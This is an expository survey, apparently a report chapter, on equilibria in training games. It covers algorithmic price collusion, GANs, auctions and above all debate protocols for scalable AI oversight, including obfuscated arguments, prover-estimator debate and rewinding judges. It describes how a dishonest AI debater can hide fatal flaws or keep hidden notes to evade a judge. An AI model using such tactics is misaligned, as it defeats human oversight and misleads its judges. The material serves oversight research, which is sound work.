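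High prices alone don't show that the algorithms have learned to collude. In a repeated game, high prices can be an equilibrium if firms punish any rival that undercuts them. But prices can also stay high because an algorithm has failed to discover that undercutting would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues called this a "failure to optimize" and tested for it by calculating the best response to each algorithm's final policy.

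In 50.5% of sessions in the main experiment, both algorithms were playing best responses in the situations that arose. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2% of the available payoff. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price for a round, its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. In over 95% of cases, this punishment made the forced price cut unprofitable.

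If punishment keeps prices high, algorithms that give less weight to future profits should collude less. A further check tested this by varying that weight. When each round's profit counted for 35% as much as the previous round's, the profit figure fell to 16%. Rounding prices up to the nearest option on the 15-price grid could by itself account for about 12%. This is good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment came mostly from policies that were close to best responses. The policies were less reliably close to best responses in other situations, and the algorithms very rarely played best responses in every possible situation.

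The dispute continues because similar prices can emerge without punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) discusses "spurious" collusion among Q-learners with no memory, which can't punish a rival because they can't base their prices on what it did. Low exploration and updating only the chosen action both contribute. For example, an algorithm might try a low price while its rival's price is also low, earn little and rarely try it again. Its estimate of that price's profit would then stay too low even after the rival raised its own price. The paper also reports doubts about whether algorithmic collusion is robust, even when the learned strategies resemble reward and punishment, and a finding that more advanced algorithms outperform Q-learning without colluding. By contrast, *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation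 of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) accepts Calvano and colleagues' account and stresses that nobody programmed the punishment scheme into the algorithms.

Another objection concerns the choice of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues found little room to exploit their algorithms after training but left open whether a rival could exploit them during training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports den Boer and colleagues' argument that, if a rival could, firms would switch to other pricing methods, so Q-learning might not remain an equilibrium choice of software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which also focuses on the designers who choose the algorithms, notes that studies of Q-learning usually count results only after the algorithms have explored, although real firms would lose money while their software experimented.

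Den Boer and colleagues also argued that standard Q-learning is too slow to be a credible threat. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* replies that learning can be made faster without building in economic knowledge. But it also describes a much faster way of updating the estimates, which typically leads to the competitive equilibrium instead of high prices. A change in how the algorithms learn can therefore determine which prices they settle on, even if the firms, customers and possible profits stay the same.

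## Equilibria among players with limited computation

An optimal player's behavior depends on which policies it can carry out. Designers of training games often prove their results for players with unlimited computation, but limiting the players' computation can change which policies form an equilibrium, and in some games it leaves none.

### What unlimited debaters can prove

To analyse debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If one debater may offer evidence, the judge can answer any question in NP, where a correct "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. A second debater can then look for a reply that defeats the evidence,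 the first can answer the reply, and so on. The answer to question q is "yes" if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict. In words, the first debater has an opening statement such that, for every reply, it has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes.

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in the class PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debaters produce the right answer. PSPACE contains every question that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form above.

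Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 100 rounds only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The range holds about 10³⁰ numbers, but the judge only does some arithmetic and one primality test.

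But Bob can point to the false half only if he knows the true count. The number of steps in the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite is roughly the square root of the size of the range, which is about 10¹⁵ here and about 10¹⁵⁰ for primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. As the range grows, the debaters' work soon becomes impossible, even though the judge's work stays small.

The newest result of this kind, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that a judge needs to read only 23 bits of a debate to settle any yes-or-no question that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits of Bob's choice and checks three of Alice's values. The paper extends the method to all of PSPACE, with a number of bits that grows only logarithmically.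 The method would save human judges time, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They point out that limited capacity can make a game with perfect information behave like one with hidden information. Two chess players see the same board, but neither knows what the other has worked out. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, "if not to refute".

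### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computation have difficulty refuting a lie, even when they know it is one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that, for every problem they had been studying, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

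They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater answers that it has none, picks some number X, and claims that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

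Suppose the debate keeps halving the disputed range, as in the prime-counting example, and about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates remain. The honest debater has to guess which half contains a factor at each split, so its chance of reaching one is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If it guesses wrong, the judge ends up checking a number that isn't a factor and finds that the dishonest debater was right about it. A debater with unlimited computation would factor RSA-2048 first, point to the correct half every time and win. If the judge accepts any argument until someone locates its flaw, honesty is therefore a best response among unlimited debaters but a poor choice under the same rules among limited ones, where the false answer almost always wins.

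The judge could instead reject any long argument if the other debater claims that it contains a flaw somewhere. This stops the false argument from winning, but true answers that need long arguments also lose, because the dishonest debater can make the same claim about an honest argument. Checking a few steps doesn't distinguish the two, since every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

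Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that flaws in a proof about primality testing are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a flaw is good evidence that the proof is sound. They worry more about arguments in ordinary language, and they give a general recipe for constructing misleading ones. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and implies its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. If the chances are independent, the probability that 20 such claims are all true is about one in a million. The argument almost certainly contains false claims, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which they are.

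Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano show two argument trees that each had around 30 claims with less than half the tree written out. A judge often needed at least 99% confidence to favour the honest side at the end of a branch, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. In this class, as in NP, one party sends a proof and the judge checks it, but the judge may use random choices when checking. The many rounds of reply that extended debate to PSPACE therefore no longer let the judge settle more questions than a single proof would.

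### When honest debaters can afford to win

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, partly address this problem by changing what a debate protocol has to guarantee. The honest debater must be able to win using only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the liar's computation is unlimited. The judge must also do far less work than the debaters and need few or no extra human judgements as the task gets longer.

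In their simplest protocol, Alice carries out a calculation of T steps and writes down the result of each one. Some steps may involve predicting what a person would say about a short passage. Bob points to one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary. If Alice has cheated, Bob can find where in roughly T steps by repeating the calculation. Unlike the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example, he never has to search for something that Alice has hidden.

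This guarantee also means that limiting the players in doubly-efficient debate does no harm to the equilibrium, as long as they can still carry out the honest policies. Suppose each player in a zero-sum game has a policy that guarantees it the value of the game against every possible opponent. If the designer restricts both players to a smaller set of policies that still includes these two, the pair remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains a new way to beat them. With an obfuscated argument, however, the limit removes the honest player's winning reply.

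Human judgements also vary, which complicates the guarantee. Irving and colleagues had left open how to debate a process with random steps, because a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that look plausible one at a time but are extremely unlikely together. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this by having the two debaters generate each random number jointly. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. If either number is truly random, so is the result. In one of their examples, a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If the opponent objects, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

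The number of human judgements needed is then proportional to K², where K limits how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in those judgements. If the probability of a "yes" from the raters shifts by at most 0.01 on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than 0.01K. The protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of T, but K may be as large as T in a long chain where each step depends on the last. A "constant amount of human judgement" can also be a large amount. Even with K = 1, the published version of the protocol needs about 20 million samples of a judgement to settle one objection, although constants in proofs of this kind are often far from the best possible.

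Two other conditions of the theorems matter more for advanced AI systems. The theorems cover only calculations that a person could in principle check by reading a complete transcript of polynomial length, and they assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the first condition can fail even for a system that reached its answer quickly, because the version of the calculation that a person can check may be longer by a polynomial factor so large that the system can't write it out. Debaters could instead break the problem into smaller questions and follow only one branch, but natural protocols of this kind are again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to deal with them.

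In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and propose a protocol that uses a single system. Doubly-efficient debate already avoids the need for equal ability, since its honest debater can beat a liar with unlimited computation. But a trained debater still has to find and use the honest policy. The single-system protocol avoids this difficulty because its judge doesn't depend on an opponent to find errors.

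The single-system protocols work in two special cases. In one, the calculation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the answer. A false answer then requires many false steps, and the judge can find one by checking at random. If at least 1% of the steps must be false, 300 random checks miss all of them only 5% of the time. In the other, the source of the judgements has a simple algebraic form. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such protocol works for all calculations. If the answer depends on every judgement being correct, the judge has to check them all. An obfuscated argument can likewise depend on a single false step.

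### Networks without an equilibrium

In the cases above, limited computation changes which policy wins. It can also remove the equilibrium. If each player in matching pennies is a network that can only show one side of its coin every time, the loser can always gain by switching to the other side, so there is no equilibrium.

Even if the networks can randomise, they may have no equilibrium if they can't produce the right probabilities. Suppose neither network can show heads with a probability between 40% and 60%. Each network must then favour heads or tails, and the other's best response is to show the same side every time, so no equilibrium exists. The closest they can get is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.24, as in the earlier example where both show heads 60% of the time.

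Researchers have studied this problem most closely in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. The other, the discriminator, sees real and artificial examples and estimates the probability D(x) that an example x is real. In the original version, the discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

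E[log D(real example)] + E[log(1 − D(artificial example))],

where E is the average over examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, analysed networks with unlimited capacity. The best discriminator then gives each example a probability P_real/(P_real + P_gen) of being real, where P_real and P_gen are the densities of real and artificial examples at that point. Against this discriminator, the generator does best by reproducing the distribution of the real data. The discriminator can then do no better than answer one half every time, and the generator can't gain against a discriminator that scores every example the same, so the pair is an equilibrium.

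Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, point out that this equilibrium requires a generator that can reproduce the data. Engineers often restrict their generators in ways that prevent this. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no equilibrium exists in a family of simple examples where the real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1 and the generator can produce only bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 1.

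A simplified version shows why. Let the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator chooses a mean u and a standard deviation w of at most 1. The discriminator scores each number x as ax² + bx, with a and b between −1 and 1, and its payoff is the average score of the real data minus that of the artificial data:

a(4 − w² − u²) − bu.

If the generator centres its output on 0, the real data are more spread out, so the discriminator chooses a = 1 to reward numbers far from 0. The generator then does best by moving its mean as far from 0 as possible. Once the mean is far enough away, the discriminator does better with a = −1, and the generator does better by moving back towards 0. For any single choice of u, w, a and b, at least one player can do better by changing its part of the choice.

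A mixture of two generators solves the problem. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, one has mean √3 and the other −√3, and each produces half the output. The combined output has mean 0 and an average square of 1 + 3 = 4, as in the real data. Every discriminator of this form now gets 0, and if the discriminator sets a = b = 0, no generator can do better either, so this is an equilibrium. But the artificial data have two humps instead of one, and the discriminator is too simple to detect the error.

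In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove that both effects occur in general. A GAN with networks of limited size may have no equilibrium when each player is a single network, for the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has none without randomising. A large enough mixture of generators can still keep the discriminator close to random guessing, and a mixture of moderate size does almost as well. They also design a single generator network, roughly the square of the usual size, that achieves an approximate equilibrium.

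They also show that a generator can win by repeating a fixed list of examples, even if the real data has vastly more variety. If the discriminator has p weights, the list only needs a length roughly proportional to p log p for any such discriminator to score it almost the same as the real data. As with an obfuscated argument, an opponent with unlimited computation would find the flaw, but the opponents in the game can't.

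An equilibrium can still exist when the players have limited capacity. When Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse their example, so that the real data have a standard deviation below 1 and the generator's must be at least 1, two common kinds of GAN have an equilibrium. They also trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 steps each, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases the generator's objective improved rapidly while its pictures lost all their quality. The networks had produced good pictures without being at even a local equilibrium. This is evidence that useful behaviour does not require equilibrium, but if the players in a debate stopped somewhere other than an equilibrium, we would still need another argument that they would be honest.

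Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a different notion, *proximal equilibrium*, in which the discriminator may adjust itself within a limited distance before the players compare payoffs. According to *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021), this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the discriminator can't adjust at all, and a *Stackelberg equilibrium* if it can adjust freely. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the generator commits first, foreseeing the discriminator's best response. Such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, even in games where no pair of single networks forms a Nash equilibrium.

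### How much larger networks help

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more hopeful result for ordinary Nash equilibria. The payoff in a game between networks is usually a complicated function of their weights, but in many games it is a simple function of what the networks do. For instance, if a player uses each of two policies half the time, its probability of winning is the average of the two policies' probabilities. The remaining difficulty is that a single network of a given size may be unable to carry out this mixture.

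A larger network can reach an approximate equilibrium because it can contain several smaller networks. Gidel and colleagues first show that a finite mixture of networks reaches an approximate equilibrium, then combine the members of the mixture into one large network. The mixture's guarantee also applies to the large network, but only against opponents as small as those members. If the large network has p weights, the theorem covers opponents with roughly ε√p weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. With a trillion weights and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 10,000 weights.

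So even with the theorem, either of two debaters of equal size might be able to exploit the other. The theorem's other conditions are also restrictive, though perhaps more than necessary. For example, a network that represents a mixed strategy must generate its choices from a single random number. Gidel and colleagues trained small networks with 16 random inputs on a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their armies among several battlefields. During training, the networks became harder to exploit and learned to avoid spreading their troops evenly or putting them all on one battlefield. This shows that a single pair of networks can get close to equilibrium in a small game, but not that they can in a game as large as debate.

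### When thinking has a cost

The models so far set a fixed limit on what players can compute. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in *Algorithmic rationality* (2015), instead let players choose any program but reduce their payoffs according to the computation it uses. They show that such games can lack a Nash equilibrium, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which randomising lowers a player's payoff.

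The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. Suppose randomising reduces a player's payoff by 0.01 a round. Whatever the other player does, always showing the better side earns at least as much as randomising would before that reduction, so neither player will randomise at equilibrium. But the game has no equilibrium without randomising, so it now has none at all. This matters little in practice in this case, because if both players show heads at random half the time, neither can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy, which makes this an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01.

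Penalties for computation can also weaken honesty in a game that still has an equilibrium. Suppose one debater either tells the truth or lies, and its opponent decides whether to check, which loses the opponent c points. The debater takes 1 point from the opponent with an unchecked lie, loses 1 point to it with a checked lie, and neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. If the debater never lied, the opponent would do better not to check, and the debater would then gain by lying. At equilibrium the debater lies with probability c/2 and the opponent checks half the time. With c = 0.1, the debater lies on 5% of questions, even though checking would expose every lie. A training penalty on long answers or heavy computation could have the same effect as c.

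AISI notes that much alignment research treats bounded rationality as a limit on computation, and asks whether other models would predict different equilibria in debate. They do in other games. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limits on memory can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. In the 100-round game described earlier, a player gains by defecting only in the last round. A simple machine with fewer than 100 internal states can't count to 100, so mutual cooperation is an exact equilibrium for such machines.

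Another model, *quantal response equilibrium*, assumes that players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake barely lowers their payoff. In its usual form, a player choosing between a right and a wrong answer gives the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e^(λg)), where g is again the payoff it loses by answering wrongly and λ measures how sensitive it is to payoffs. With λ = 10, a debater would answer wrongly less than 1% of the time when g is 0.5, but 45% of the time when g is 0.02. Its opponent would also make mistakes and miss some refutations, which would lower g and make wrong answers even more common. Under this model, a debate game in which honesty is only slightly better than lying would produce many wrong answers, even if honesty were the best policy on every question.

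## Debate rules and the kind of equilibrium they guarantee

How much a debater loses by lying depends on its opponent. A designer who proves that honesty is the best strategy must therefore specify which opponents the proof covers, and that choice determines what training must achieve before the proof applies to real networks.

### What each guarantee asks of training

If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is at least as good as lying against every opponent. The one-round prisoner's dilemma shows why dominance is worth aiming for. If a player cooperates with probability p and its opponent with probability q, the player's expected payoff changes with p at the rate −(1 + q), which is negative for every q. Gradient steps therefore push the player towards defecting, even if the opponent plays badly or keeps changing.

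A Nash equilibrium only requires each policy to be a best response to the other player's equilibrium policy. In matching pennies, Even has no reason to keep playing heads 50% of the time unless Odd does too, so training has to bring both players to equilibrium together.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other responds. If Even leads, it should show heads half the time, because Odd would exploit any other frequency. Odd then averages zero whatever it does, so always showing tails is a best response, and this pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because Even could win every round against this Odd by always showing tails. Even stays at 50% only if it takes into account that Odd would then switch to heads, which an ordinary gradient learner doesn't do. To train for a Stackelberg equilibrium, a developer has to bring the follower close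 to a best response each time the leader changes.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) revises the protocol and corrects an error in the original main theorem. Alice is the prover. Bob, the estimator, never has to point to a false step.

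1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. After d levels, a human judge decides the claim that remains.

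The payoffs depend on a number ρ that the designer chooses. At the start, Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) with the probability that Bob gave to her answer. At each level k, counting down from d to 1, a computer draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out whether they make the current claim true. Alice then receives

s(v − p)/ρᵏ,

where v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if not, and p is the probability that Bob gave the claim earlier. The sign s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". At the end, k is 0 and the human verdict supplies v. Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. Alice therefore earns by predicting how Bob's estimate of a claim will disagree with his estimates of its parts, or with the judge.

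Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the question is whether most do. Let d be 1 and ρ be 4. Alice correctly answers yes, but Bob gives this a probability of only 20%, so she averages 0.2/16 = 0.0125 at the start. She says "too low" and lists the studies. If Bob now estimates the studies accurately, this implies that the majority is certain, and Alice receives (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2. If he sticks to 20%, he has to underestimate at least one supporting study by 0.2 or more. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms that it supports the drug, and she receives at least 0.2. Either way she ends with at least 0.2125, whereas an honest Bob would have limited her to 1/16 = 0.0625.

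This works because the conclusion doesn't depend on any single study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most t, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρt. ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and q for an argument that needs all of its q steps to be right. In the second case, Bob can deny the conclusion while underestimating each step by only 1/q. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. She also didn't think the protocol solved her original examples of obfuscated arguments.

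Bob's tactic also works against a dishonest Alice. If exactly one of her q sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can consistently reject her conclusion while giving each sub-claim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, where his estimate is off by only 1/q, so she earns little. Stability therefore matters for letting an honest Alice win, but Bob can stop a dishonest Alice without it.

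The main theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, she can average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. And for every policy that Alice might adopt, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most

(1 − δ)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where δ is her error rate and η is a small number that the designer chooses. A wrong answer therefore costs her about 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and d is 3.

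The second half lets Bob's policy depend on Alice's, so the result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that her error rate is below 5c when three conditions hold. The players are within c/ρ^(d+1) of this equilibrium, η is also c/ρ^(d+1), and Alice has stable arguments that she can complete on all but a similarly small fraction of questions. To guarantee 95% accuracy in the same example, training would have to come within 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, of equilibrium. For scale, the final judgement alone is worth up to 1. The guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice might still lie successfully on a few.

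### How much the estimator has to compute

In the theorem, Bob is a circuit of about q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² gates, ignoring a constant factor, where n is the length of the question. Each gate may run Alice's policy. If q, d and ρ stay fixed, Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice, as Buhl and colleagues require.

But the factor grows exponentially with q, because Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. With 99 studies, 2^(3q) is a 90-digit number. Even with five sub-claims at each of three levels, all supporting a conclusion decided by majority vote (so ρ is 5/3), the formula gives roughly 900 billion times n gates for 95% accuracy. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained Bob might need far fewer gates. Pfau, replying to Barnes, suggested that the existence of such a Bob may be too weak a result to matter in practice.

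The proof also gives no way to train Bob. Its construction starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Each step finds a test, based on Alice's policy, that can distinguish Bob's estimates from the true answers, then adjusts the estimates slightly. A limited number of adjustments is enough, which keeps the finished circuit small. But each one requires comparing Bob's estimates with the true answers, which are what the debate is meant to discover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure.

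Bob also has to know what Alice knows, which he does in the proof because he can run her policy. Irving wrote in the same discussion that in practice the two should be similar models, and Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways Bob can't defend against.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice trains against something close to a best response. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models with this kind of update schedule and did not get truthful play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that a developer could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had succeeded, since a capable Bob would keep it low if she often lied. This test works only if Bob is close to a best response,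 because a lying Alice can also get a high payoff against an undertrained Bob.

### A debate that limits sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules for the same class of arguments. Alice answers the question, breaks it into q sub-claims and states an answer to each. She loses if her conclusion doesn't follow from these answers under a rule agreed in advance, such as majority vote. Bob can then win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim and Alice breaks it down in the same way. After d levels, a human judge checks the one claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

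Suppose Alice lists 66 of the 99 papers in a field as supporting a claim, when at most half of the 99 do. At most 49 of the papers on her list can support the claim, so at least 17 are misreported, and checking one at random finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. For a field of any size, if she lists two thirds of the papers, this probability is at least (2/3 − 1/2)/(2/3) = 1/4. But if she lists only 50 of the 99, a single misreported paper could create a false majority, and a random check might have just a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

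*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this reasoning to other rules. Bob gives each sub-claim i a non-negative weight tᵢ so that any set of sub-claims that could overturn Alice's conclusion, if her answers to them were wrong, has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9.

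If the total weight exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. When Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a set that could overturn it, so their weights sum to at least 1. Since the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, where papers on the same side are interchangeable, but it could be hard for a complicated rule with exponentially many sets to consider.

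An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated from the true answers, is at most ρ, so the two protocols cover the same arguments. With ρ = 4, Alice has to list at least 66 of the 99 papers. If only 60 support the claim, the claim is true, but she can't defend it by majority vote unless the designer raises ρ to about 5.5.

Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64. If the debaters repeat the debate 191 times and Alice loses whenever any repetition exposes her, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 95%. This takes 191 human judgements, while the full tree of sub-claims has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every step of the argument has to be right, ρ equals q and this advantage disappears.

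This is a worst-case guarantee, so Bob has at least this chance of catching any wrong answer Alice gives, however she argues. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from the verdicts it requests. Suppose every step in a tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and the judge answers a different question for each claim at the bottom. Then, for any method that checks m of these claims, some set of changes to the human answers would reverse the conclusion but have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of affecting a claim that the method checks. A method therefore needs at least 0.9ρᵈ checks to be right 95% of the time. In the example, this minimum is 58 checks, and the protocol uses 191.

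### Is a dominant strategy easier to train for?

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. They say that, in practice, training for dominant-strategy equilibria is "much more stable and tractable" than training for Stackelberg equilibria, but they cite no evidence for this and report no experiments.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate, so no other policy can do better. Bob's random sampling guarantees him a chance of success in a single debate, but it isn't a dominant strategy. If Alice always misreports the first paper on her list, for example, he would do better to pick that paper every time. Repetition makes sampling nearly dominant, because he then catches almost every lie.

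Even with this qualification, Bob's recommended policy in the new protocol doesn't depend on Alice's, so he no longer has to adapt whenever she changes hers. He also doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. If the rule for combining sub-claims is explicit, a developer could write Bob as an ordinary program instead of training him.

If Bob is a trained network, however, he may not have learned to sample well. If he never catches a lie, Alice wins whether she lies or tells the truth. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because the definition allows ties, but gradient descent does not push her toward it.

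Training may even favour lying if honest arguments are harder to construct. Suppose Alice succeeds with probability h when she argues honestly, and her lies win unless Bob catches them, which he does with probability c. Honesty wins more often only if h is greater than 1 − c. In a single debate with c = 1/64, h would have to exceed 98%. If repetition raises c to 0.95, h only has to exceed 5%.

Learning agents can miss a dominant strategy in repeated auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is dominant. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated repeated auctions between two learning agents that valued the item at 1 and 0.5. Both used multiplicative weights, an algorithm that favours bids that would have done well in earlier rounds. Truthful bidding would have produced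 a price of 0.5, but the price averaged about 0.27. The high bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, the low bidder earned nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so it had no reason to settle on 0.5 and kept bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that this happens in general for two such agents with different values.

In other auctions, learners do come to bid truthfully. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that learners converge to truthful bidding in second-price auctions if their values change at random from round to round. Each bidder then faces varied competition and keeps learning which bids are profitable. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) show that when values stay fixed in a second-price auction, the low bidder learns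 to bid truthfully if it learns strictly faster than the high bidder, but not if the high bidder learns at least as fast.

Aggarwal and colleagues also show that an auctioneer can solve the problem by adding enough randomness to make bidding one's true value strictly better than any other bid. The low bidder then sometimes wins, and both learners converge to truthful bidding. The auctioneer loses some revenue compared with truthful bidding in an ordinary second-price auction. Over T rounds, this loss grows roughly as T^(3/4) if the rules never change, but only as √T if the auctioneer returns to a second-price auction after an initial learning phase.

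These auctions differ from debate in many ways, but their failure is more worrying because the agents learned after each round what every possible bid would have earned, which is far more than a debater learns from winning or losing. If Bob never catches Alice's lies, she is in the same position as the losing bidder, since she earns the same reward whether she lies or is honest. The remedy is also similar, in that lies have to fail often enough during training for honesty to earn strictly more. A developer could train Bob first, or have the judge check some sub-claims at random regardless of what Bob does.

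For some problems, the judge can do all the checking. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient single-system protocol for the robust calculations that Chen, Kalai and Xi studied. The judge restores the system to a saved state before each new question, so its answers can't depend on what else the judge has asked. The protocol fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of human judgement, a typical run needed about 76 judgements, even when the calculation itself used 67 million, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was less than one in a trillion. The judge could then catch lies without a trained opponent, but the system would still have to learn to give correct answers.

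## Where gradient descent goes in a game

Even if a game has an equilibrium that the networks can play, gradient descent may not take them there. They may circle the equilibrium without getting closer, or settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The second failure is harder to detect because training looks finished.

### Circling the equilibrium

Matching pennies becomes simpler with two new variables, y = 2p − 1 and x = 2q − 1, where p and q are again the probabilities that Even and Odd show heads. Even's expected payoff is then

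f(x, y) = xy.

Even changes y to raise this number, and Odd changes x to lower it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where both show heads half the time.

If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same moment, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes from x² + y² to

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

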